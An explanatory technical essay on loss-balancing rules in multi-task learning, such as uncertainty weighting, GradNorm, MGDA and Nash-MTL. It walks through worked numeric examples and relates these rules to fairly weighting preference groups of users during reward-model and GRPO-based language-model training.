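# What multi-task loss balancing research implies for equitable alignment across user groups

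## How one model is trained for many tasks or many groups of users

Multi-task learning means training one machine-learning model to do several tasks at once. A car's vision system, for instance, has to label each pixel of a camera image as road, vehicle or pedestrian (semantic segmentation) and estimate how far away each pixel is (depth estimation). *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an example of tasks that benefit from joint training, because both depend on picking out the objects in the scene. Joint training also requires someone to decide how much each task counts, since each has its own data and its own measure of success.

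Developers of language models face a similar problem when users disagree. They adjust a chatbot using people's judgments of its answers, and some people want two sentences where others want two pages. One response is to sort users into preference groups, treat the members of each group as sharing one reward function during training, and handle each group as multi-task researchers handle a task. Methods published in 2025 and 2026 do this to give every group a fair share of the training signal. The benefit of a fair share is less clear for a group whose preferences the model cannot satisfy.

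### Adding up the losses

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. A loss is a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the examples for one task. In the usual arrangement, which Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, set out formally, all tasks share one set of parameters, and each task has a further set of its own that produces its particular output. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of the losses:

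L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Lᵢ is the loss of task i, and wᵢ is its weight. Researchers call this use of a weighted sum scalarization because it turns a list of losses into a single number. To reduce L, the training program computes the gradient of each loss, which lists how steeply that loss rises as each parameter increases. It then moves the shared parameters a small step against the weighted sum of the gradients. A task with a large weighted gradient therefore has a large influence on how the shared parameters change.

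The unit in which a task's error is measured acts as a weight on that task, even when the explicit task weights are equal. Suppose that a single shared parameter θ fixes both of the car's outputs. The depth error in metres is θ − 1, and the depth loss is its square, (θ − 1)². The segmentation loss is (θ − 3)². Both task weights are 1, and θ starts at 0. The gradients are then −2 for depth and −6 for segmentation, so segmentation supplies three quarters of the first step, and training settles at θ = 2, halfway between the two tasks' best values. If depth is recorded in centimetres instead, the error becomes 100 times larger and the loss 10,000 times larger. The initial depth gradient is then −20,000, while the segmentation gradient is still −6, and training settles at about θ = 1.0002, almost exactly the best value for depth. A task weight of 1/10,000 on depth would restore the original balance.

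*Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (Kendall, Gal and Cipolla, 2017) reports that the best weighting of losses in real vision models depends on whether the data record distance in metres, centimetres or millimetres. Learning the weights automatically does not always remove this dependence. *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch* (Subedi, 2026) describes a synthetic test that multiplied the losses by factors of up to 1,000 without changing the tasks. The overall score of the automatic rule that Kendall and colleagues proposed fell from 0.780 to 0.637, while a rule that Subedi designed to resist rescaling stayed at about 0.78.

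The number of examples also affects how much each task shapes the model. A task that supplies nine tenths of the training batches gets nine tenths of the updates, whatever its nominal weight, and *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) notes that some methods balance tasks by changing how often training samples each one. So no setting is neutral. Sener and Koltun add that if one set of parameters is better at depth estimation and another is better at segmentation, nobody can rank the two without first stating how much each task matters. According to *AutoScale* (2025), finding good weights efficiently is still a major open challenge.

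Researchers accept the drawbacks of training one model for several tasks because sharing can help, especially where data are scarce. Nigam, Amara and colleagues (2026), in *D2ML*, trained networks to predict the results of three successive stages of drug screening, with 21,228, 1,273 and 114 training molecules respectively. At the middle stage, sharing one network body across all three raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured results from 0.271 to 0.402, compared with separate networks. At the smallest stage, the correlation on held-out molecules rose only from 0.420 to 0.443, which is within the variation between training runs. Sharing can also cause negative transfer, in which training on one task makes the model worse at another than separate training would.

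### Training on people's preferences

Preference training usually has three steps, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe in general form. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second network that assigns each answer y a score r(y), so that differences in score predict the choices. The common Bradley–Terry model sets

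P(a person prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

so that equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 points predicts that about 88% of people choose the higher-scoring answer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers with higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

A widely used algorithm for that last step is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its "group" is a set of answers to one prompt and has nothing to do with groups of users. The model samples k answers, 64 per question in the original experiments, and the reward model scores them r₁ to rₖ. Each answer then receives an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse it scored than a baseline, in this case the average of the set:

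Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₖ)) / std(r₁, …, rₖ)

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the rewards were on a scale of 0 to 100, they would be 20, 40, 60 and 80, but the advantages would be the same. The scale of the rewards therefore doesn't matter within one prompt.

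The division can also amplify noise. Rewards of 0.102, 0.104, 0.106 and 0.108 also yield advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four almost equally bad answers thus produce advantages as large as those of four answers of different quality, and if the tiny differences are reward model errors, the update reinforces those errors. If all four rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and *OR Else* (2026) cautions that the value of the estimate depends on how diverse the rewards are. If the model's answers to a group of users are all about equally bad, that group may therefore generate either no learning signal or a strong one made mostly of noise.

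### Where groups of users differ from tasks

Most of the setup for training on many tasks also applies to preference groups. Each group has a weight and a loss or average reward, and all groups share parameters. But tasks such as depth estimation and segmentation have separate outputs, and a better depth map doesn't make the segmentation worse. For this reason, Ruchte and Grabocka (2021) argue in *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective* that tasks need not compete if the network is large enough. They tested the claim on images that each contain two overlapping items, with one task per item, and measured how far a jointly trained network fell short of separately trained ones on a combined accuracy score. With two handwritten digits, the shortfall shrank from 0.010 in a network of about 20,000 parameters to 0.001 in one of 14 million. With a digit and a piece of clothing, it started at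 0.043 and levelled off at about 0.02.

Sener and Koltun argue instead that tasks rarely coexist without competing. The experiment is consistent with both views. Small networks force tasks to compete and larger ones do so much less, but dissimilar tasks may keep competing as networks grow.

A model trained for many groups of users can answer each group differently if it receives the group as part of its input. Such a model is called a conditioned policy. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) train one on written user profiles. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) do the same in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, using a variant of GRPO that compares each reward with past rewards from the same preference group. This resembles multi-task learning with separate outputs, but a profile in the prompt gives a group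 no parameters of its own, so groups can still compete for the network's capacity.

A common policy gives everyone the same answers. Suppose that half of the users are content only with short answers and the other half only with long ones, and that the policy gives a short answer with probability p. The first half is then content with a share p of the answers and the second half with a share 1 − p. These shares add up to 1 however the policy is trained and however large the network is. The finding that larger models reduce conflict between tasks does not help here, because the groups conflict over the answer itself.

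### What a balancing rule can equalize

"Equal learning signal" covers several aims. A group's learning signal is the size and direction of the update it contributes to the shared parameters, and a rule that claims to equalize it has to pick a measure. In *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) sort one family of rules by whether they use each loss's scale, speed of decrease, estimated uncertainty or value on held-out data. Other rules work on the gradients directly.

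A group's achievable optimum is the lowest loss that a given type of model could reach if it were trained for that group alone. Excess loss is the group's current loss minus that optimum.

The choice can reverse which group gets priority. For example, two preference groups might both start training with a loss of 1. Group A's feedback is erratic, so no model of this type could bring its loss below 0.75. Group B's loss could fall to 0.10.

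| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group that gets more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current loss | 0.80 | 0.50 | A |
| Gradient size | 0.2 | 0.8 | A |
| Progress (share of starting loss left) | 80% | 50% | A |
| Excess loss | 0.05 | 0.40 | B |

Three of the four measures favour the group with almost nothing left to gain. Excess loss avoids this, but calculating it requires the lowest achievable loss, which nobody knows before training. It also depends on the units in which each task's loss is measured, so *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides each task's excess loss by its starting value before comparing tasks.

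GRPO rescales the advantages within each prompt so that their spread is the same across prompts. The gradients can still differ, because they also depend on how strongly the model's probabilities respond to parameter changes. A preference group with more prompts also still contributes more updates.

### Why a group may stay dissatisfied

He and colleagues split a loss into three parts. Estimation error is the gap between the current model and the best model of its type, approximation error is the gap between the best model of that type and the best model of any type, and Bayes error is what remains because the data are random. These errors explain some of the reasons a model may perform badly for a group, but preferences introduce others.

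- **Inconsistent or noisy feedback.** Members of a group, or one person on two different days, choose differently between the same two answers. The loss stays high however good the model is. The users may even be content with the answers, since it is only their choices that the model fails to predict.
- **Conflict with other groups.** A model of its own would satisfy the group, so its achievable optimum is good. The shortfall appears when a common policy has to serve others as well.
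- **An ability the model lacks.** Wang and colleagues give the example of users who want highly technical, specialized answers and whose rewards are consistently low. Extra weight helps only as far as training can teach the skill.
- **Too little data, or a poor reward measure.** Extra weight on a handful of examples repeats them without adding information. If the reward model misjudges what the group values, its scores can be high while the users are unhappy.
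- **A request that the developer's rules forbid.** The model might well be able to comply, and the developer intends that it should not.

A preference is strictly unsatisfiable when even the best achievable result for it is poor. Noise, a missing ability and a binding prohibition all have this effect. Conflict between preferences makes one unsatisfiable only under a shared policy, and a lack of data can be temporary. Ding and colleagues studied a lack of data in a setting where AI simulators label most comparisons and represent some people less accurately than others. In their tests, they used the dataset's own labels as the human answers for 20% of the comparisons, chosen to favour a designated group and the people whom the simulators represented worst. This closed 75 to 86% of the average gap in preference prediction between training only on simulated labels and training only on true labels.

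The causes of conflicting preferences are hard to tell apart. Halpern and colleagues point out that standard reward modelling treats conflicting preferences as noisy readings of one shared truth. The data may not allow anything better. If each person supplies only one comparison, an indifferent population that chooses at random looks the same as one split evenly between two strong and opposite views. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish them.

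### Four aims for dividing welfare

None of the balancing rules defines what makes a result good for everyone, but welfare economics and moral philosophy offer several candidate definitions. Let uᵢ be the welfare that group i gets from a policy, and let the n groups be equal in size.

- Utilitarian: maximize u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.
- Maximin: maximize min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).
- Leximin: sort the welfare levels so that u₍₁₎ ≤ u₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎, and prefer the policy with the higher u₍ⱼ₎ at the first position j where two policies differ.
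- Nash: maximize u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, with all welfare levels positive.

Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The utilitarian sum is 4 for both answers. The first answer has a higher Nash product (4 against 3) and a higher minimum (2 against 1), so it ranks higher under the other three aims.

Maximin and leximin can rank two policies differently when the lowest level is the same under both. Suppose three groups get 1, 2 and 6 under one policy and 1, 4 and 4 under another. Maximin ranks the policies equally, while leximin also compares the second-lowest levels and so ranks the second policy higher. This difference matters whenever one group stays at the bottom under every policy the developer could train.

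Ding and colleagues put most of this range into one formula. They add a fixed constant to each uᵢ, then maximize the weighted sum of uᵢ^ρ/ρ, or of log uᵢ when ρ is 0. With equal weights, ρ = 1 gives the utilitarian sum, ρ = 0 gives the logarithm of a Nash product, and a sufficiently negative ρ gives the maximin outcome. Lowering ρ favours whoever is currently worst served, while the weights set fixed priorities that the developer chooses for other reasons. In their own use of the formula, uᵢ measures how accurately the training labels represent a person, not how well the finished model serves that person.

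All four aims assume that welfare levels are known, and the choice of units matters here too. If one group's rewards run from 0 to 100 and another's from 0 to 1, the first group dominates the utilitarian sum and the second nearly always has the minimum welfare. The Nash ranking of policies can change if the zero point moves, but not if one group's rewards are rescaled, because multiplying that group's welfare by 100 multiplies every policy's product by 100.

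## Street-scene models: weighting tasks by noise, gradient size or speed of learning

Many of the rules for setting task weights automatically come from computer vision, where researchers in 2017 and 2018 wanted one network to describe a whole scene from a single photograph. Kendall and colleagues used Cityscapes, a set of street images from several cities, with 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation. In their model, a shared encoder turns each image into features, and three small decoders turn those features into outputs. One decoder does semantic segmentation, another estimates depth, and the third does instance segmentation, which means telling one car from the next. The third decoder predicts, for each pixel, the centre of the object it belongs to.

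Researchers usually chose the weights for such losses by trial and error, and a single trial could take days. Poor weights were costly, as the results on low-resolution versions of the images show:

| Training | Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | Object-centre error in pixels (lower is better) | Inverse depth error in pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate models | 59.4% | 4.61 | 0.640 |
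| Joint, equal weights | 50.1% | 3.79 | 0.592 |
| Joint, best fixed weights from a search | 62.8% | 3.61 | 0.549 |
| Joint, uncertainty weighting | 63.4% | 3.50 | 0.522 |

The overlap score is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. With equal weights, segmentation did worse in joint training than when trained alone, while the other two tasks improved. The search produced weights of 0.89 for segmentation, 0.10 for depth and 0.01 for object centres. Uncertainty weighting, the automatic rule that Kendall and colleagues proposed, needed no search and did slightly better than those weights on every task, but researchers dispute whether such rules generally beat well-tuned fixed weights.

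### Weighting by noise

Uncertainty weighting starts from a statistical model of the training data. Each recorded value is assumed to equal the network's prediction plus random noise, whose standard deviation σ differs between tasks but is the same for every image. If the noise follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the parameters that make the data most probable are those that minimize the sum, over tasks, of

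L/(2σ²) + log σ

where L is the task's mean squared error. The network learns each σ along with its other parameters. A larger σ shrinks the first term and so lowers the task's weight, while the second term stops σ from growing without limit.

For a given L, the best σ is the one at which the derivative is zero:

−L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, so σ² = L

Substituting this value back leaves ½ + ½ log L. Training therefore minimizes half the sum of the log losses, plus a constant. The gradient of ½ log L is the gradient of L divided by 2L, so each task's weight is proportional to 1/L. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) derives inverse-loss weights for other common losses too, and computes them directly instead of learning σ.

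Inverse-loss weights solve the problem of units, because a change of unit that enlarges a task's loss shrinks its weight by the same factor. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that the scale cancels out whenever σ is at its optimum, but a network that learns σ gradually has to reach that optimum first. Kendall and colleagues tried starting values of log σ² between −2 and 5, and σ settled within about 100 training steps each time. However, multiplying a loss by 1,000 moves the best log σ² by 6.9, almost the full width of that range. The time σ takes to adjust may explain why the rule lost accuracy in Subedi's rescaling test.

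The rule also gives less weight to a task with a high noise floor. If noise keeps one task's loss above 0.75 while another task's loss can fall to 0.10, the weight 1/(2L) stays below 0.67 for the noisy task but can reach 5 for the other. Statisticians similarly give less weight to noisier measurements, because they provide less information about the quantity being estimated.

But σ² equals the entire current loss, whatever the loss consists of. A task that the network has barely begun to learn has a high loss, so it gets a low weight even if its data contain no noise. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* acknowledges that the learned value reflects the model's capacity and the amount of data it has seen, as well as noise.

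Early success can therefore increase a task's weight further. On the full-size Cityscapes images, the weights for segmentation, depth and object centres were in the ratio 23 : 1 : 0.22 after 500 training steps and 43 : 1 : 0.16 at the end. Much of the difference between the weights comes from units, since the object-centre loss is a distance in pixels. The change over time comes from the losses. The estimated variance for segmentation fell from 0.60 to 0.075, so its weight rose eightfold, while the weight for object centres only tripled.

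Uncertainty weighting can favour a model with unequal losses, because minimizing the sum of the log losses is the same as minimizing the product of the losses. A model with losses of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same total loss as one with losses of 0.1 and 0.9, but the products are 0.25 and 0.09, so the rule favours the unequal model. The Nash aim maximizes the product of welfare levels. If welfare is 1 minus the loss, the products are again 0.25 and 0.09, so the Nash aim favours the equal model.

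### Balancing the pace of learning

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, proposed a rule that raises the weight of tasks that are falling behind. It tracks the share of its starting loss that each task still has, and divides this share by the average share across tasks. The result is r, which is above 1 for slow tasks and below 1 for fast ones. GradNorm then sets a target for the size of each task's weighted gradient:

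target gradient size = average gradient size × r^α

The exponent α controls how strongly the rule favours slow tasks. With α = 0, every task has the same target, which is perhaps the most literal form of an equal learning signal.

At each training step, the program measures the gradients on the last layer that all tasks share and adjusts the task weights to bring the gradient sizes closer to their targets. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to the number of tasks. In the experiments on indoor scenes, this added only about 5% to the training time. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) points out that the calculation does not account for how noisy each task is.

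Suppose one of two tasks is stuck at 90% of its starting loss and the other has reached 10%. The average is 50%, so r is 1.8 for the stuck task and 0.2 for the other. With α = 1.5, the value that worked best on indoor scenes, the stuck task's target is (1.8/0.2)^1.5 = 27 times the other's.

If the task was slow because other tasks had been dominating the shared parameters, the larger gradient helps it catch up, and its target then falls. If the task has already reached its achievable optimum, its loss stays at 90% of its starting value. Its target then grows relative to the other task's as the other task improves, and is 76 times as large when the other task's loss has fallen to 5% of its starting value. At the optimum, the average gradient over all the data is zero, but the gradient from a single batch of noisy examples usually isn't, and enlarging it mostly pushes the shared parameters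 in random directions.

The indoor experiments showed GradNorm's benefits for tasks that could still improve. Chen and colleagues trained networks on about 90,000 images to estimate depth, the direction that each surface faces, and key points of the room's layout. In one type of network, the surface-direction error was 0.142 for a separate model, 0.155 with equal weights, 0.158 with uncertainty weighting and 0.139 with GradNorm. GradNorm also had the lowest depth error of the four, at 0.629 metres against 0.658 with equal weights, even though it cut the weight on depth to below 0.10. The network learned depth quickly, and the task needed less of the training signal than equal weighting gave it.

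Photographs of faces exposed the weaknesses of both rules. Chen and colleagues trained a network to locate five facial landmarks, such as the eyes and nose, and to classify gender, smiling, glasses and the direction of the head. These are the test errors on the larger images, in per cent:

| Rule | Landmarks | Gender | Smiling | Glasses | Head direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.8 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 8.1 | 38.9 |
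| Uncertainty weighting | 7.2 | 38.1 | 18.4 | 8.1 | 38.9 |
| GradNorm | 6.5 | 14.4 | 15.4 | 8.1 | 38.9 |

Gender classification was clearly learnable, since GradNorm reduced its error to 14.4%. Uncertainty weighting shifted weight towards the landmarks, and its gender error was more than twice GradNorm's. The last two columns, glasses and head direction, are the same under every rule because the network always predicted the most common answer for both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that GradNorm would tend to keep raising the weights of such tasks, and suggest that future versions detect these tasks and leave them out of the calculation.

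GradNorm did well here despite the two stuck tasks, perhaps because these runs used α = 0.2. At that setting, a ninefold difference in r makes the target gradient only about 1.6 times larger. The experiment also doesn't show that the two tasks were impossible. A different network might well have learned to recognize glasses, and this network's loss curves couldn't have shown that.

### Putting slow or difficult tasks first

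Liu, Johns and Davison (2018), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention*, simplified GradNorm with a rule called dynamic weight averaging. It needs only the losses from the last two epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. For each task k, the program divides the more recent loss by the earlier one to get a ratio qₖ. The weight for the next epoch is

wₖ = K × exp(qₖ/T) / (exp(q₁/T) + … + exp(q_K/T))

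where K is the number of tasks and T, the temperature, makes the weights more even as it rises. Liu and colleagues used T = 2. If one task's loss stays the same over an epoch and another's halves, their ratios are 1 and 0.5, and their weights become 1.12 and 0.88.

When a task cannot improve, this rule raises its weight much less than GradNorm does. The task gets slightly more weight while others are still learning quickly, and when all the losses level off, every ratio is 1 and the weights are equal again. However, dynamic weight averaging can't correct a large difference in scale. As long as losses are falling or flat, no task can get more than about 1.65 times the weight of another at T = 2, whereas the change from metres to centimetres requires a correction by a factor of 10,000.

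In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the design of the network often mattered more than the weighting rule. On Cityscapes, a standard network that split into separate tasks only at its last layer scored 50.2% to 51.2% for segmentation overlap with equal weights, uncertainty weighting and dynamic weight averaging. A network of similar size that let each task select its own features from the shared ones scored 53.0% to 53.9%. On indoor scenes, dynamic weight averaging raised the standard network's overlap from 15.9% to 16.9%, but lowered the feature-selecting network's overlap from 17.7% to 17.2%. Tasks that can select their own shared features seem to depend less on how a developer weights them.

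Other researchers wanted to favour difficult tasks explicitly. Guo, Haque and colleagues, in *Dynamic Task Prioritization for Multitask Learning*, a 2018 paper, compare a network to a pupil who spends more time on the harder school subjects. They argue that a network wastes resources when it goes on perfecting tasks it has already mastered. Their rule measures difficulty by a performance score κ between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, and sets the weight to

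w = −(1 − κ)^γ × log κ

Used alone, these task weights worked best with γ = 1. At that setting, a task at 90% accuracy has a weight of 0.01 and a task at 50% has 0.35, about 33 times as much.

Guo and colleagues tested the rule on photographs that contained at most one person. A single network classified the image, outlined the person, drew a box around them and located their joints. Locating the joints (pose estimation) was the hardest task. Prioritizing it raised its score from 47.7 with equal weights to 56.1, and the other three scores rose too. A fixed weight of 0.97 on pose estimation raised that score almost as much, to 56.0, but the score for drawing boxes fell to 65.9, compared with 79.3 under the dynamic rule. When the researchers reversed the rule to favour easy tasks, the pose estimation score fell to 32.9.

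This is good evidence for giving more weight to a hard task that the network can still learn. It doesn't show what happens when a task's best possible accuracy is low. If label noise limits accuracy to 50%, the task keeps its weight of 0.35 for the rest of training.

A model can also score well on a task without having learned it. In the face experiment, always predicting the most common answer gave 91.9% accuracy on glasses and 61.1% on head direction. The formula would treat glasses as nearly mastered and give head direction 28 times as much weight, although the network had learned nothing useful from the images about either. The same could happen with a preference group whose members choose the longer answer nine times out of ten. A reward model that always predicts the longer answer would be about 90% accurate for that group without having learned anything else its members care about.

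### The same task under different rules

The methods rest on different assumptions about why a task's loss is high. *TSCL* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025), a paper on hiding messages in images, describes how uncertainty weighting makes smaller updates for tasks with high losses, to avoid large steps in a wrong direction, while the rule of Guo and colleagues gives difficult tasks more weight so that easy ones don't crowd them out. Either approach is reasonable if its assumption is correct.

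The table shows the task weights that each rule gives preference group A, whose feedback is erratic, and group B, rescaled so that each pair adds up to 2. As before, A's loss has fallen from 1 to 0.80 and B's from 1 to 0.50. Their lowest achievable losses are 0.75 and 0.10, and their unweighted gradient sizes are 0.2 and 0.8. Applying all the rules also requires the losses from an epoch ago, assumed to be 0.81 and 0.55, and the share of each group's choices that the model predicts, assumed to be 70% for A and 85% for B. The GradNorm weights are those that would meet its targets exactly.

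| Rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty weighting | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| GradNorm (α = 1.5) | 1.78 | 0.22 |
| Dynamic weight averaging (T = 2) | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Dynamic task prioritization (γ = 1) | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| Weights proportional to excess loss | 0.22 | 1.78 |

GradNorm gives group A eight times the weight of group B, and excess loss gives almost exactly the reverse. If A's feedback were in fact consistent, and more training could reduce the model's loss on A to 0.10, only the last row would change, to 1.27 for A and 0.73 for B. The first four rows would stay the same because those rules use only current losses, gradient sizes and accuracy. These four rules therefore cannot distinguish a group that the model has not yet learned to serve from one that it cannot serve any better.

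This is why He and colleagues weight tasks by excess loss. A developer could roughly estimate the lowest achievable loss for a group by training a separate model for it, or by asking the same people to make the same comparisons twice. If group A's members contradict themselves as often as the model mispredicts them, giving them more weight is unlikely to help. If they are consistent, uncertainty weighting would lower their weight just because the model has been slow to learn their preferences.

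The four papers' results don't show which rule is best in general either. Uncertainty weighting raised segmentation overlap by 13 percentage points over equal weights in Kendall and colleagues' experiments, but by only one point in Liu and colleagues' standard Cityscapes network. In Guo and colleagues' tests, it lowered the score for drawing boxes around people from 75.3 to 65.0. The networks and tasks differed, and researchers may also have tuned their own rule more carefully than the rules they compared it with.

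### Making the losses equal

Researchers are still trying to balance how fast tasks learn. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason when it reports that some tasks converge early and stop improving even when no strong conflict exists between them. *NTKMTL* (2025) describes the convergence speed of several tasks inside one network as highly challenging to characterize, and uses neural tangent kernel theory, a mathematical approximation of how a network's outputs change during training.

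Another 2025 method, introduced in *Scalable Bilevel Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Learning*, compares the losses themselves. Later versions of the paper call it LDC-MTL, for loss discrepancy control. The method first normalizes the losses so that differences in units matter less. It then solves two nested problems: the inner one is to train the model on a weighted sum of the losses, and the outer one is to choose weights that make the gaps between the normalized losses as small as possible. LDC-MTL thus aims for similar results on all tasks, whereas GradNorm sets targets for gradients. LDC-MTL also avoids handling each task's gradient separately, which takes time and memory in proportion to the number of tasks.

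The standard summary score for these comparisons is the average percentage by which a joint model does worse than separate models, so lower is better. On Cityscapes, LDC-MTL scored −0.57, roughly matching separate models, while uncertainty weighting scored 5.89, which is clearly worse. Kendall and colleagues had found uncertainty weighting better than separate models on every task, but they used a different network and a third task. The tests of LDC-MTL also covered indoor scenes, celebrity photographs and molecular properties.

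Street scenes suit this approach because segmentation and depth estimation both improve with training. If one loss can't fall far, the gap can also narrow because the other task gets worse. Suppose we divide each group's loss by its starting value, and group A's erratic feedback keeps its loss from falling below 0.75. Group B's loss could reach 0.10, but the two can be equal only if B's stays at 0.75 or above. Pushing towards equality would then make B's answers worse without improving A's.

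## Conflicting gradients: bargaining between tasks and the plain weighted sum

Rules such as GradNorm and uncertainty weighting adjust how strongly each task affects the shared parameters, but they don't account for the direction of each task's gradient. Two gradients of the same size can point in opposite directions. Since 2018, researchers have developed methods that compare the tasks' gradients at every training step to search for an update that helps all the tasks. Some of these methods use definitions of a fair bargain from economics. Other researchers doubt that gradient-comparison methods improve on a plain weighted sum of the task losses.

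### When two gradients conflict

Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two tasks' losses. Their inner product, g₁ · g₂, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If training moves the parameters a small distance against g₁, task 2's loss falls when the inner product is positive and rises when it is negative. Researchers call a negative inner product a gradient conflict. More generally, if the parameters move against some vector d, task i's gain from the step is gᵢ · d, which measures how fast its loss falls.

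For example, g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) have an inner product of −1.2, so they conflict. Adding them gives d = (1.4, 0.8). Task 1 gains 2.8 from this step, but task 2 gains −0.2, so its loss rises.

A method called PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", removes the harmful part of each gradient before adding them. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, set out the procedure. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad replaces g₁ with

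g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

where ‖g₂‖ is the length of g₂. The result is at right angles to g₂, so it neither helps nor harms task 2. PCGrad treats g₂ in the same way and adds the two results. In the example, they are (1.28, 0.96) and (0, 0.8), and their sum is (1.28, 1.76). Task 1 now gains 2.56 and task 2 gains 0.64.

Task weights of 1.3 and 2.2 would have produced exactly the same step. Kurin and colleagues prove that, in general, PCGrad is equivalent to changing the task weights at every step.

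### Three ways to share the gain

Sener and Koltun used the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri had published in 2012. MGDA chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the task gradients as short as possible. If this sum is not zero, a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers every task's loss. This works because the same calculation finds the step, among all steps of a limited length, that makes the smallest gain on any task as large as possible, as Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) point out in *MGDA-Decoupled*, so MGDA is a maximin rule for a single training step.

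For two tasks, the weight on task 1 is

α₁ = (g₂ − g₁) · g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if the formula falls outside that range. Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 0.1). These gradients are at right angles, so there is no conflict, but task 1's gradient is ten times longer. The formula puts 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of the weight on task 1. The combined gradient is (0.0099, 0.099), with a length of about 0.1, and each task gains 0.0099.

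Adding the gradients would have produced gains of 1 for task 1 and 0.01 for task 2. MGDA equalizes the gains by reducing task 1's by 99%, without increasing task 2's. A larger step size would make up for the short step, but most of the movement would still be along task 2's gradient.

Nash-MTL treats the tasks as parties to a negotiation and chooses the step of fixed length that maximizes the product of their gains. According to *Feed m Birds with One Scone* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), the method finds the weights by solving a system of equations in which each task's weight is 1 divided by its gain. In the example, the weights are 1 and 10 and the step is (1, 1). If a change of units made task 2's loss ten times larger, its weight would fall to 1 and the step would stay the same.

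FairGrad, which Ban and Ji introduced in 2024, covers the whole range between adding the gains and protecting the smallest one. If uᵢ is task i's gain, it maximizes the sum of

uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α)

or the sum of log uᵢ when α = 1. This has the same form as Ding and colleagues' welfare formula, with ρ = 1 − α, so α runs from the utilitarian sum at 0 through the Nash product at 1 towards maximin.

The table shows what each rule does with g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (0, 0.1) if every step has length 1.

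| Rule | Step | Gain for task 1 | Gain for task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, PCGrad, FairGrad with α = 0 | (0.995, 0.100) | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| Nash-MTL, FairGrad with α = 1 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.707 | 0.071 |
| FairGrad with α = 2 | (0.421, 0.907) | 0.421 | 0.091 |
| MGDA, FairGrad as α grows without limit | (0.100, 0.995) | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Compared with the plain sum, Nash-MTL makes task 2's gain seven times larger and reduces task 1's by less than a third. Switching from Nash-MTL to MGDA raises task 2's gain by another 0.029 but lowers task 1's by 0.607.

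### A group that cannot improve

If g₂ is zero, MGDA puts all the weight on task 2, because the shortest combination is then zero. *A Simple General Approach to Balance Task Difficulty in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) explains that MGDA stops here because no direction improves every task. Training also ends for task 1, even if it could still improve a lot.

Vári-Kakas and colleagues show this happening in a problem with two parameters. One loss is lowest everywhere on a circle, and the other is lowest at a single point on that circle, so following the circle to that point would minimize both. MGDA reached the circle, where the first loss had a gradient of almost zero, and stalled there. Adding the two gradients with equal weights reached the shared optimum in 1,201 steps.

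In that problem, the task with no gradient was fully satisfied. But MGDA uses only the gradients, so it would also stop for a preference group that is still unhappy but whose loss the model cannot reduce any further. One such group could end training for all the others without any benefit to its own members.

The other methods handle such a group differently. A zero gradient conflicts with nothing, so PCGrad follows task 1's gradient. Nash-MTL's equations have no solution, because every step gives task 2 a gain of zero and 1/0 is undefined. If g₂ is tiny but not zero, Nash-MTL still takes the step (0.707, 0.707) in the example, and task 1 keeps 71% of the gain it could have had alone. FairGrad's formula still works at a gain of zero if α is below 1, and the best step is then the one that is best for task 1 alone.

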